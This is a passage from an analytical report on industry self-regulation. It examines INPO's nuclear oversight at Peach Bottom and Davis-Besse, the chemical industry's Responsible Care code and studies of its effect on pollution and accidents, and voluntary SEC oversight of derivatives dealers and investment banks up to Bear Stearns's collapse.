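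The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up INPO and can close a reactor, which INPO cannot do. INPO meets the NRC four times a year, notifies it of serious problems at particular plants, and encourages utilities to let NRC inspectors read their INPO reports. If a member ignores INPO, it can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to the board of directors, and finally suspend the company's membership, though as of 2007 it had never done so.

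### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how these pressures worked on a company that resisted them. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a 12-page letter to the chairman of a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president and chief operating officer, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

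In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance at the plant was declining. They told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that supervisors would not confront employees about poor work. A second team came a year later, earlier than usual, and Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". INPO gave the plant a rating of 5. *Changing Business as Usual* states that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for almost 15 more months.

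INPO and the NRC both pressed the company during that time. Pate met Everett and Austin privately in April 1986, after operators had mishandled control rods. In June the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and in November its chairman spoke to Everett privately. The company launched two successive improvement programmes. INPO raised the grade to 4 after an inspection in October 1986, evidently unaware that operators were sleeping on shift.

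Six contract engineers from General Electric exposed that. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. They complained to management without success and then went to the NRC, which ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987. The agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). *Changing Business as Usual* says INPO's concerns prompted the order, while Pate's letter says the whistleblowers did. INPO had by then been right about the management for more than two years.

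The company blamed its operators. INPO formed a five-person industry panel at Everett's request to advise on the recovery, but in August 1987 the company sent its plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel. Pate warned the board's committee that improvements would probably not last, because headquarters had not changed its approach. In September the NRC refused to accept that the problems lay mainly in the plant, and INPO's inspectors gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5. When INPO presented its criticisms in October, Everett asked, in effect, why it was raising them when the company had just reorganised.

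In December Austin resisted a request to let INPO see the interviews from the company's internal investigation, then agreed. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. In a letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that the company had removed operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters, and asked it to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman.

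Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues. Five days later Austin resigned, according to TMIA, a campaign group. On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire and that it had recruited a new president and a new head of nuclear operations from other utilities (NRC, *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*, 1988). In May the NRC's chairman, Zech (1988), told the Senate that the company needed substantial changes at all levels before a restart. In July Stello proposed action against both the company and the individual members of the shift crews (*Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, 1988).

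The chronology suggests that INPO had limited influence at Peach Bottom, although the industry came to see the case as a symbol of INPO's power. From December 1984 to March 1987, INPO's private warnings to two executives changed little. NEIL had been entitled to INPO's reports on the plant since November 1984, but Pate mentions no action by the insurer before the shutdown, and no attempt by INPO to bypass the executives and go to the board. INPO's criticism carried more weight once the reactors were shut down and the directors had formed a committee to find out why. INPO then affected the outcome by arguing that a reorganisation would fail if it left the same managers in charge.

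### Better performance, and who deserves the credit

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after INPO's founding. In the early 1980s a typical plant generated 63 per cent of what it could have produced by running at full power all year, a measure called the capacity factor, and shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007, INPO reported, the median capacity factor was above 91 per cent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

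These figures cannot isolate INPO's effect, because every utility joined and left no plants outside for comparison. They also do not compare performance before and after INPO, which already existed in the early 1980s. Meanwhile, regulation tightened after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience with plants that had been fairly new in 1979, and electricity deregulation later brought new owners with stronger reasons to keep reactors running. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gave the utilities' own teams most of the credit and named NEIL and two other industry bodies alongside INPO.

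According to Camacho, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This result depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without INPO, which nobody observed.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* instead explains how INPO gained influence over companies that had previously kept to themselves. It is a qualitative case study that relies heavily on officials' own accounts. Interviews are better suited than output statistics to explaining this influence because they can reveal why a chief executive gave in to peers. They are much weaker evidence of how far the risk of an accident fell, because the officials had often helped build the system they were describing and spoke when its success already seemed clear.

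The absence of another meltdown does not settle the matter either. Suppose 100 reactors run for 45 years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown in any year. The chance that none melts down is about 64 per cent. If the plants were ten times safer, it would be about 96 per cent. A clean record is likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence for the safer one.

The rise in output helps to explain why utilities cooperated, because much of what INPO asked for paid for itself. A 1,000-megawatt reactor with a capacity factor of 91 per cent produces about 2.5 terawatt-hours a year more than at 63 per cent, which gives its owner 44 per cent more electricity to sell. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

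### Secret grades and the hole at Davis-Besse

INPO does not publish its grades or its reports on individual plants, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. In December 1993 another group, Public Citizen, compared INPO's evaluations with the NRC's assessments of 56 facilities and reported many differences. At Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, INPO had listed five problems. Public Citizen said the NRC's assessment omitted three and contradicted INPO on the other two.

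The NRC (1994) replied that comparing the documents was misleading, because INPO listed detailed findings from a single visit of about two weeks, whereas the NRC summarised 12 to 24 months of inspections. The agency had covered one of the three omitted problems in its other reports, and it considered the other two either minor or a matter of INPO's own requirements. It saw no contradiction on the last two. However, its review found that the responsible NRC supervisor had not read INPO's report on Davis-Besse, although agency procedures required it, and that similar lapses had occurred at other sites. Such lapses weaken the regulator's role as a backstop, because it can miss warnings it is entitled to see.

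There is still a reasonable case for secrecy, because employees are likely to tell inspectors more, and inspectors to write more bluntly, if they do not expect the report to appear in court or in a newspaper. Pate's letters were blunt, but keeping them private also made them easier to ignore.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant came close to a serious accident in 2002. On 5 March its owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from a leaking nozzle had corroded more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, to hold back the pressurised water. GAO (2004), the audit office of Congress, considered the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

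Warning signs had been present for years. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes air coolers so clogged with acid particles that staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002. Filters that normally lasted a month sometimes needed daily replacement, and in 1999 they began to collect reddish-brown material containing iron oxide. Staff found acid deposits on the lid in 1996, 1998 and 2000. Meanwhile, the number of engineers at the plant fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

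According to the task force, some outside reviewers noted the long history of leaks but did not connect the symptoms. The NRC, which regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, did not connect them either. INPO inspected plants about every two years, so at least one of its teams probably visited while the coolers were clogging. But peer inspectors share the industry's mistaken beliefs as well as its knowledge. Much of the industry, like the NRC, believed that dry acid deposits on a hot reactor lid would cause little corrosion, and an inspector from another utility who saw the deposits might well have thought the same.

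The penalties came from outside INPO. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, and the company agreed to a $28 million settlement. FirstEnergy later went to arbitration with NEIL over its insurance. According to the NRC, an analysis FirstEnergy commissioned for that dispute concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, much faster than the company's earlier reports had suggested.

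INPO called Davis-Besse "a defining moment". It told every plant to study the case with its managers and to investigate conditions that nobody could readily explain. In 2005 it added safety-culture principles to its inspection criteria, and by 2007 it reported that every American plant had carried out its recommendations. Outsiders have little way to judge whether its inspectors would now recognise a similar pattern, because the evaluations are still private.

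### The five tests

| Test | INPO |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Every US utility with a nuclear plant |
| Precision | Written objectives, but the overall grade depends on judgement |
| Verification | About 20 inspectors every two years, many of them from other utilities |
| Penalty | A poor grade in front of other chief executives and higher premiums; only the NRC can close a plant |
| Cost of leaving | Probable loss of insurance |

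Precision is INPO's weakest point, partly by choice. Imprecision matters less here than it would in a pact between racing rivals, because two utilities that disagree about whether a plant deserves a 3 or a 4 have no reason to make their own plants less safe. A low grade usually brings visits and borrowed experts.

The insurer deters members from resigning to avoid punishment, because a utility without insurance might have to shut down. The chemical makers' Responsible Care code had no similar deterrent when it began. The nuclear system's weakness is the long interval between a bad grade and the loss of insurance or a licence, in which Peach Bottom remained for more than a year.

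INPO's members also had better reasons to enforce their rules than the Nasdaq dealers did, though both groups relied on people from the industry to judge their peers. A dealer who overlooked another dealer's abuses could profit from the same wide spreads, but the utilities that supplied INPO's inspectors gained nothing from carelessness at another company's plant and might lose their own plants because of it.

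### Monopolies under a strong regulator

INPO began under unusually favourable conditions because most electric utilities in 1979 had local monopolies. A company in Pennsylvania took no customers from one in Georgia, so it could lend engineers and open its control room without helping a competitor. A careless utility also could not gain at a careful one's expense, as a firm that races alone does in the repeated game. Deregulation later brought some competition. INPO reported in 2007 that members still shared safety information freely, but kept some cost and marketing data to themselves and could not use INPO's information for commercial advantage.

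The NRC also existed before INPO, and no company could build or run a reactor without the NRC's approval. The oil spill commission recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling but warned against copying it exactly. *Changing Business as Usual* notes that drillers work in changing locations with varied technology and might fear exposing trade secrets to inspectors from rival firms. They would also want assurance that cooperating on safety would not lead to antitrust claims. Frontier AI companies guard their methods closely and compete for the same customers, so in these respects they resemble the drillers more than the utilities. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) nevertheless draws lessons for them from nuclear power.

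The nuclear industry is becoming less like the one that founded INPO. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors in April 2026, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, Camacho reported. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year, and Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. Many of the new developers have only designs on paper, so they have no working plant to lose if another company has an accident.

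At the same time, the NRC plans to reduce its inspections of power plants. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended such changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture and has told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's inspections of Peach Bottom were also intrusive, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down.

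## Chemical makers from 1984: a code without penalties, then with outside audits

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injuring many thousands more. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) quotes the company's chairman, Warren Anderson: "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Anderson had reason to spread the blame, but competitors also expected to suffer. A broker complained that insurers now had "an excuse to say no" to anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. Careful chemical companies had no equivalent of the good INPO grade that could lower a nuclear utility's premiums.

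The industry was already losing public trust. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 per cent. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In the early 1980s, Dow's Canadian subsidiary found that people living more than about six kilometres from its plants judged Dow by their view of the whole industry.

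Gunningham (1994) argues in *Policing Pollution* that large companies therefore depended on small ones. Dow or Du Pont could clean up its own plants and still suffer for an accident at an obscure paint company. The large companies chose Responsible Care as a way to improve the others.

### The Canadian code

In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page, non-binding Statement of Policy on Responsible Care. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, recount that a dozen members signed it in 1983. Several others hesitated, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might treat the statement as the company's standard of care. In 1984, after Bhopal and a poll showing wide public distrust, the association made the commitment a condition of membership. It hoped that voluntary action would head off stricter regulation.

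The lawyers had a point, because under most Canadian environmental rules, once the prosecution proves an offence, a company escapes liability only by showing that it took proper care. Courts judge this partly by what is normal in the industry, so a voluntary code can raise the legal standard even for firms that never signed it. Moffet and colleagues expected Responsible Care to have this effect on chemical companies. However, when an Alberta court endorsed a settlement with the polluter Prospec Chemicals in 1996, it required certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, instead of Responsible Care.

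Experts from member companies turned the statement into six codes with 152 elements. A panel of 12 outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed six or seven drafts of each code. From 1993 the association required members to report their emissions, and in 1994 it introduced outside verification. Between 1992 and 1999 members cut total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent while their output grew. Government reporting rules and legal limits contributed to the fall. Members accounted for more than 90 per cent of Canadian capacity, so there were few non-members to compare them with.

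The Canadian association rarely used its power to expel. By 1998 it had asked one member to leave, for neglecting public outreach. When a member broke the law, officials had to choose between keeping the company, which would damage the code's credibility, and expelling it, which would end their influence over a firm whose next accident would still hurt the remaining members.

### What American members promised

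The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required its members, who produced most of the industry's output, to take part. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergency planning, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship (responsibility for a product after it leaves the plant).

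The codes required activities but set no targets for results. Under the pollution prevention code, for example, a company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it chose how much to reduce them. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a consultant who compiled totals for the association saw individual members' results. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had expelled none. Antitrust law limited the other penalties it could use.

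The association gradually applied more pressure. In 1996 it set a deadline of 31 December 1999 for members to adopt every practice, and began giving a board committee the names of lagging members. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure. From 1998 each member had to set at least one performance goal and publish its progress, and in June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the list among them.

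Companies responded to the code very differently. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 medium-sized firms in which some merely wrote down what they already did, while others committed substantial money and senior managers' time. All 16 had begun auditing the companies that transported their chemicals. The code thus had its most consistent effect on these carriers, which had to satisfy the code's members to keep them as customers.

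### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because since 1987 federal law had required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, rising to 160 by 1996, but these firms were large and owned about a third of the plants.

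Adding up pounds of pollution would treat food colouring like a chemical weapon, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its danger. They used the amount that a company could spill before it had to notify the authorities. One pound of arsenic, which has a one-pound limit, therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated, for each year and each branch of the industry, the emissions E* to expect from a plant with s employees:

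E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

The values of α, β₁ and β₂ came from the plants in that branch. A plant that emitted more than E* was dirtier than others of its size and type. A firm's score was the average gap between its plants' emissions and E*, with more weight on larger plants. The yearly change in that score measured whether the firm was improving faster or more slowly than its peers.

Members tended to be larger, more specialised in chemicals and better known to the public than non-members, as one would expect of firms with the most to lose from a bad industry reputation. They were also dirtier than similar firms and worked in dirtier branches of the industry. Most of the 1990 members had probably joined the association before it had a code, for its lobbying and other services, so their pollution is weak evidence of adverse selection, in which the code itself attracts dirtier firms. The firms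 that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence. They were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but by a smaller margin, and King and Lenox saw no rush of dirty firms to join.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in the yearly change of a firm's score was 0.045, about a ninth of a standard deviation of that change. The gap was statistically significant, but it could reflect some lasting difference between the two groups, such as older equipment. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself over time. Firms still improved more slowly as members, but the gap was no longer significant. This second test was weak because it relied on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

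King and Lenox also compared emissions before and after the code began. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points from 1990, while members' rose by about 2. They suggest that the code may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, or already have made the easiest cuts. Total emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a chemical company could truthfully advertise large reductions that Responsible Care had not caused.

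The paper supports the conclusion that members did not improve faster, but only weakly supports the claim that they improved more slowly. Nevertheless, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported without qualification that members' progress had been "significantly slower".

### A second look at pollution

The comparison is difficult because firms choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if firms with unusually stubborn pollution join to get help, and better than it is if firms that were going to clean up anyway join for the publicity.

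Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not directly affect pollution at a particular plant. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana joins too, although nothing else has changed there. If plants that enter the programme for such reasons then pollute more or less than similar plants outside it, membership is a plausible cause.

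Membership appeared to raise a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than three years of cuts. Pollution relative to plant size rose by a similar 15.1 per cent.

The method depends on assumptions that are hard to check. If Dow also used the technology it developed in New Jersey to cut pollution in Louisiana, events in New Jersey would directly affect Louisiana's pollution and the comparison would be invalid. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used trade association membership before 1989 to predict which firms took part, but long-standing members may have differed from other firms in ways that affected their later pollution.

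The estimate also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier working paper with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The programme's effect was more favourable at plants that had been dirtier to begin with, but it produced a clear reduction at only about 1 per cent of members' plants. Both versions, like King and Lenox's paper, are evidence against a substantial average improvement. It is less clear whether membership made pollution worse, and the 15.9 per cent figure is not settled.

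### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants and 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants belonging to members, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. The estimated reduction was 85.9 per cent for accidents related to the programme's codes or to failures in chemical processes.

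In slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants. An accident counted if it killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The programme looks beneficial only when the members' rate is compared with the model's estimate of what it would have been without the programme. That estimate is 4.31, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants.

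The adjustment relies on federal rules for a group of hazardous air pollutants. A firm that emits many of these has to install controls anyway, so it gives up little by joining Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the controls, such as burning off fumes before they leave a chimney, do not prevent explosions or falls. If that is right, a lower accident rate among firms that join for this reason is probably due to the programme. But stricter air rules might also lead managers to inspect their equipment more carefully, and the model's estimate of Responsible Care's effect would then include the effect of those inspections.

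A simpler method, which compares members' plants with non-members' plants that look alike on paper, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Added to the observed rate of 1.59, that implies a fall of roughly 30 per cent. This method cannot account for dangers missing from the records, so it may understate the benefit if members ran riskier processes. The main estimate in the slides is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, and the estimate for fatal accidents is not significant. Members' plants had only about 126 accidents in the whole period, so chance could have affected the results substantially. The evidence suggests some improvement in safety but does not establish how much.

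Responsible Care could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that preventing an accident saves a company money on liability and insurance, and that much of the work is staying attentive. Plants audited their own safety, chief executives signed the reports, and leading firms' executives pressed laggards at regional meetings. Cutting toxic releases, however, often means rebuilding a production process, and the company might get nothing in return because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals. On this account, a code without penalties can help managers do what already pays, as nuclear operators did when they reduced costly shutdowns, but it has much less power over a firm that profits from breaking it.

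### What investors thought

The chemical companies had also wanted to stop one firm's accident from harming the rest. To test whether Responsible Care achieved this, Barnett and King studied the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They found 359 possible accidents in newspapers and kept 92, after removing irrelevant or poorly documented events, accidents without injuries, Bhopal itself and cases where other company news might have moved the share price.

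For each accident, Barnett and King compared share prices over the following five days with the prices predicted from the wider market. The company responsible lost 1.01 per cent of its value on average, and a death added a further loss of about 2.6 per cent. Other chemical firms lost more value from an accident elsewhere in the industry after Bhopal than before it, and less after Responsible Care began. The results also suggested that an accident at a member company did less damage to the rest of the industry than it would have without the programme.

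Members could gain this benefit without becoming cleaner. They held thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising to humanise the industry. Barnett and King suggest that people who already know about a plant's risks learn less from an accident there, so they have less reason to turn against other plants. Investors may also have been forgetting Bhopal by the 1990s, and the public reporting of toxic releases that began in 1987 made it easier to tell firms apart. Comparing periods cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from those of the code.

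King and Lenox had pointed out the danger in this. Overfishing directly reduces what fishermen can catch, whereas pollution hurts chemical companies mainly by damaging their reputation. Their association can therefore help them by improving that reputation without reducing pollution. The share-price evidence is consistent with this having happened, so a shared reputation can give firms a strong reason to create a code but little reason to enforce it.

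### Outside auditors

The association had offered members an outside review since 1994, but did not require it. The reviewers were a consultant, managers from the chemical industry and at least one person from the local community. They checked whether a company had a system, such as a written plan for transport accidents, but not how well it worked. The company owned the report and could keep it private. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

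The association overhauled the programme from 2002 and required certification by outside auditors from 2005. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by King, describes how research contributed to the change. King says the industry at first resisted the findings, then replaced the programme's leaders, introduced outside verification and designed a system for disciplining and helping members that failed to comply. King cites a federal government report that credited the research with a direct role in the change.

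The research was probably one influence among several. The association began pressing its laggards in 1996, and by 1998 some industry leaders were saying publicly that gentle pressure might not be enough. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need ISO 14001 certification. The association tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford wanted an independent auditor. So chemical companies had a commercial reason to accept outside audits before King and Lenox's paper appeared in 2000. King's article also states the paper's result more firmly than the paper did. It reports slower reductions by members but omits the test in which the difference was no longer statistically significant.

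Two later studies estimated the effect of mandatory certification by comparing the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at non-members' plants over the same years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

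These results weigh against the idea that an auditor is enough, but they do not prove that certification was useless. Many members had accepted voluntary reviews before 2005, so the new rule may have changed little for them. Accidents are also rare. If they were as frequent as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, Li and colleagues' 10,315 observations would include only about 130 accidents, too few to reliably detect a modest improvement. Rarity is less of a problem for the emissions study, because plants report emissions every year.

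A likelier explanation is that the auditors checked the wrong thing for this purpose. A management-system certificate shows that a company has procedures for setting goals, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes, but the company can still choose a modest goal for reducing pollution. King's article is more optimistic and cites 2005 research that found members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research appeared in the year certification became mandatory, so it cannot show what the requirement achieved.

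### The five tests

| Test | Original US scheme, 1989 | With mandatory certification, from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Members of the trade association only: about a tenth of firms and a third of plants | Still members only |
| Precision | More than 100 practices, but no required results | A management system that an auditor can check, but no required level of emissions |
| Verification | Self-assessment signed by the chief executive | Outside auditors |
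| Penalty | Expulsion in theory, never used in the first decade | A disciplinary system, according to King |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of the association's services and the programme's good name | Much the same, plus the certificate, which some customers may value |

Certification greatly improved verification and helped with precision. It did little about coverage, since hundreds of firms stayed outside the scheme, and it did not give members much more to lose by resigning. A brokerage needs FINRA's permission to operate and a nuclear plant needs insurance, but an American chemical company could leave its trade association and keep making chemicals.

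Chemical distributors were in a weaker position, and their code became stricter sooner. They buy from manufacturers, whose obligations under Responsible Care included checking on distributors. Members of the National Association of Chemical Distributors were tired of a different audit from each supplier and pressed for a single inspection by an outside firm. The association had adopted a code in 1991, and in 1995 it expelled three companies for rejecting a check of their written policies. In 1998 it voted to make on-site audits compulsory, and it ended the membership of nine more companies that refused to be inspected.

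A group of 18 manufacturers also paid for a second kind of inspection, for distributors of especially hazardous chemicals. The ordinary audit might confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks, while the second inspection recorded how its workers actually unloaded them. The manufacturers could read the report before deciding whether to do business with the distributor. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. However, when Nash wrote, no study had measured whether the distributors' code reduced spills or accidents.

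## Derivatives dealers and investment banks, 1994 to 2008: voluntary oversight before the financial crisis

Chemical companies worried about each other because the public could not tell them apart. Derivatives dealers had a more direct reason to worry, since they owed each other money. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, an interest rate or the oil price. Dealers sold many of these contracts privately instead of on an exchange, and one dealer's failure could spread losses to the others. GAO (1994) warned that sudden failures among the 15 major American dealers might force the government to intervene to save the financial system.

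Large losses soon followed, though not at those dealers. In December 1994 Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy after losing about $1.7 billion on investments made with borrowed money. In February 1995 Barings, a 200-year-old British bank, collapsed after one employee lost more than $1 billion on futures and options.

### Six firms offer to report

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulated firms that traded securities and futures. Many private derivatives were neither securities nor futures, so a securities firm could trade them through an affiliate that no federal agency regulated. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996) points out that the capital rules may have encouraged this. If a customer owed a regulated broker $10 million on an interest-rate swap, the broker could not count any of that money toward its capital, whereas an unregulated affiliate had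 no capital requirement to meet.

Members of Congress introduced six bills on derivatives in 1994, including proposals to make dealers register with the SEC. Financial industry groups "uniformly" opposed legislation, according to FX Markets' *GAO Derivatives Report Raises Concerns About Foreign Exchange Implications*. Leading securities firms had already offered the SEC voluntary reports that April. The SEC then brought six of them together as the Derivatives Policy Group: CS First Boston, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers.

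The group announced its framework for voluntary oversight on 9 March 1995, hoping to prevent a crackdown by Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995). The group's chairman, Gerald Corrigan of Goldman Sachs, had run the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He described its six members as normally "competitors to the death".

Five of the firms agreed to report to the SEC and the CFTC every quarter. The sixth, CS First Boston, dealt through an affiliate that the Bank of England regulated. The reports covered:

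- the 20 largest amounts that individual trading partners owed the firm, without their names, which the agencies could request;
- the credit quality of everyone who owed it money, by rating, industry and country;
- its monthly trading revenue;
- the total volume of its contracts.

The firms also agreed to follow common internal controls, to warn less expert customers about risks, and to estimate their "capital at risk", the weekly loss they expected to exceed only once in 100 weeks. Each firm used its own computer model for the estimate. Bank regulators multiplied a similar estimate to set the capital a bank must hold, but the six firms rejected any link between their estimates and capital requirements. Outside auditors reviewed the models but gave no opinion on them, because there was no accepted standard for judging them.

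By August 1996 the two agencies had received every report the firms had promised. The framework specified no consequence for a firm that stopped reporting, and neither agency had explicit power to examine the affiliates or order them to change. Officials told GAO that firms had a reason to comply because the agencies supervised other parts of their business and a breach would hurt their reputations. But the promise was easy to keep, since the firms had to describe their risks but not limit them.

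None of the six 1994 bills passed. They expired with that Congress before the firms published their framework, so the framework cannot have defeated them. Four more bills had followed by June 1996, including one to let the Federal Reserve create a self-regulatory organisation for derivatives dealers, roughly what FINRA is for brokers today. All four stalled in committee. The framework probably helped to stop them by giving Congress a reason to wait. In a later note on the recommendations in its report *Financial Derivatives* (1994), GAO wrote that the group's voluntary action had "replaced the urgency for congressional action". The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, also resisted legislation, partly because, he said, "I would not know precisely what to ask for".

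### The SEC's programme for investment banks

A 1999 law let investment banks ask the SEC to supervise their whole corporate group. In 2004 the SEC created another voluntary arrangement, the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. A bank that joined let the SEC supervise its parent company and unregulated affiliates. In return, its brokerage arm could use mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed.

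The banks had two reasons to accept, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The new method treated their capital more favourably, and the European Union would have restricted their business there unless they showed that an American regulator supervised the whole group. The SEC directly supervised five banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase also joined, but the Federal Reserve remained their main supervisor.

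Each parent company had to hold capital worth at least 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at less than their full value. The programme did not limit total assets relative to capital. A bank with $330 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital would have a ratio of 12.5 per cent if risk weighting reduced its assets to $80 billion. It would comfortably meet the requirement, yet a fall of about 3 per cent in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital.

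The liquidity rule required a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans, on the assumption that lenders would still lend against good collateral. Four of the five banks also had to keep at least $10 billion in cash and liquid securities, while Bear Stearns, the smallest, had to keep $5 billion.

In early March 2008 Bear Stearns had $21 billion in liquid assets, more than four times its requirement. During the week of 10 March rumours spread that it was short of cash, and lenders refused to renew even secured loans. On 14 March the New York Fed provided emergency funding through JPMorgan, which agreed two days later to buy the bank. By its own figures, Bear Stearns had met the capital and liquidity requirements throughout.

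The inspector general found that SEC staff had noticed many of Bear Stearns's weaknesses. Before the bank joined the programme, they knew that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short of staff and at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities. But they did not make the bank reduce its mortgages or its borrowing, and the inspector general's expert found no sign that they had pressed it to raise capital before March 2008. The SEC had admitted four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them. It also let the banks' internal auditors carry out checks that its own rule reserved for outside auditors. About 25 people worked on the programme.

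Bear Stearns had doubted the assumption behind the liquidity rule. From November 2006 it looked for lenders who would commit to secured loans in advance, and it tested its finances against a 60-day crisis in which such loans might not be available. It still ran out of money, even though it had prepared for something closer to what happened than the SEC required.

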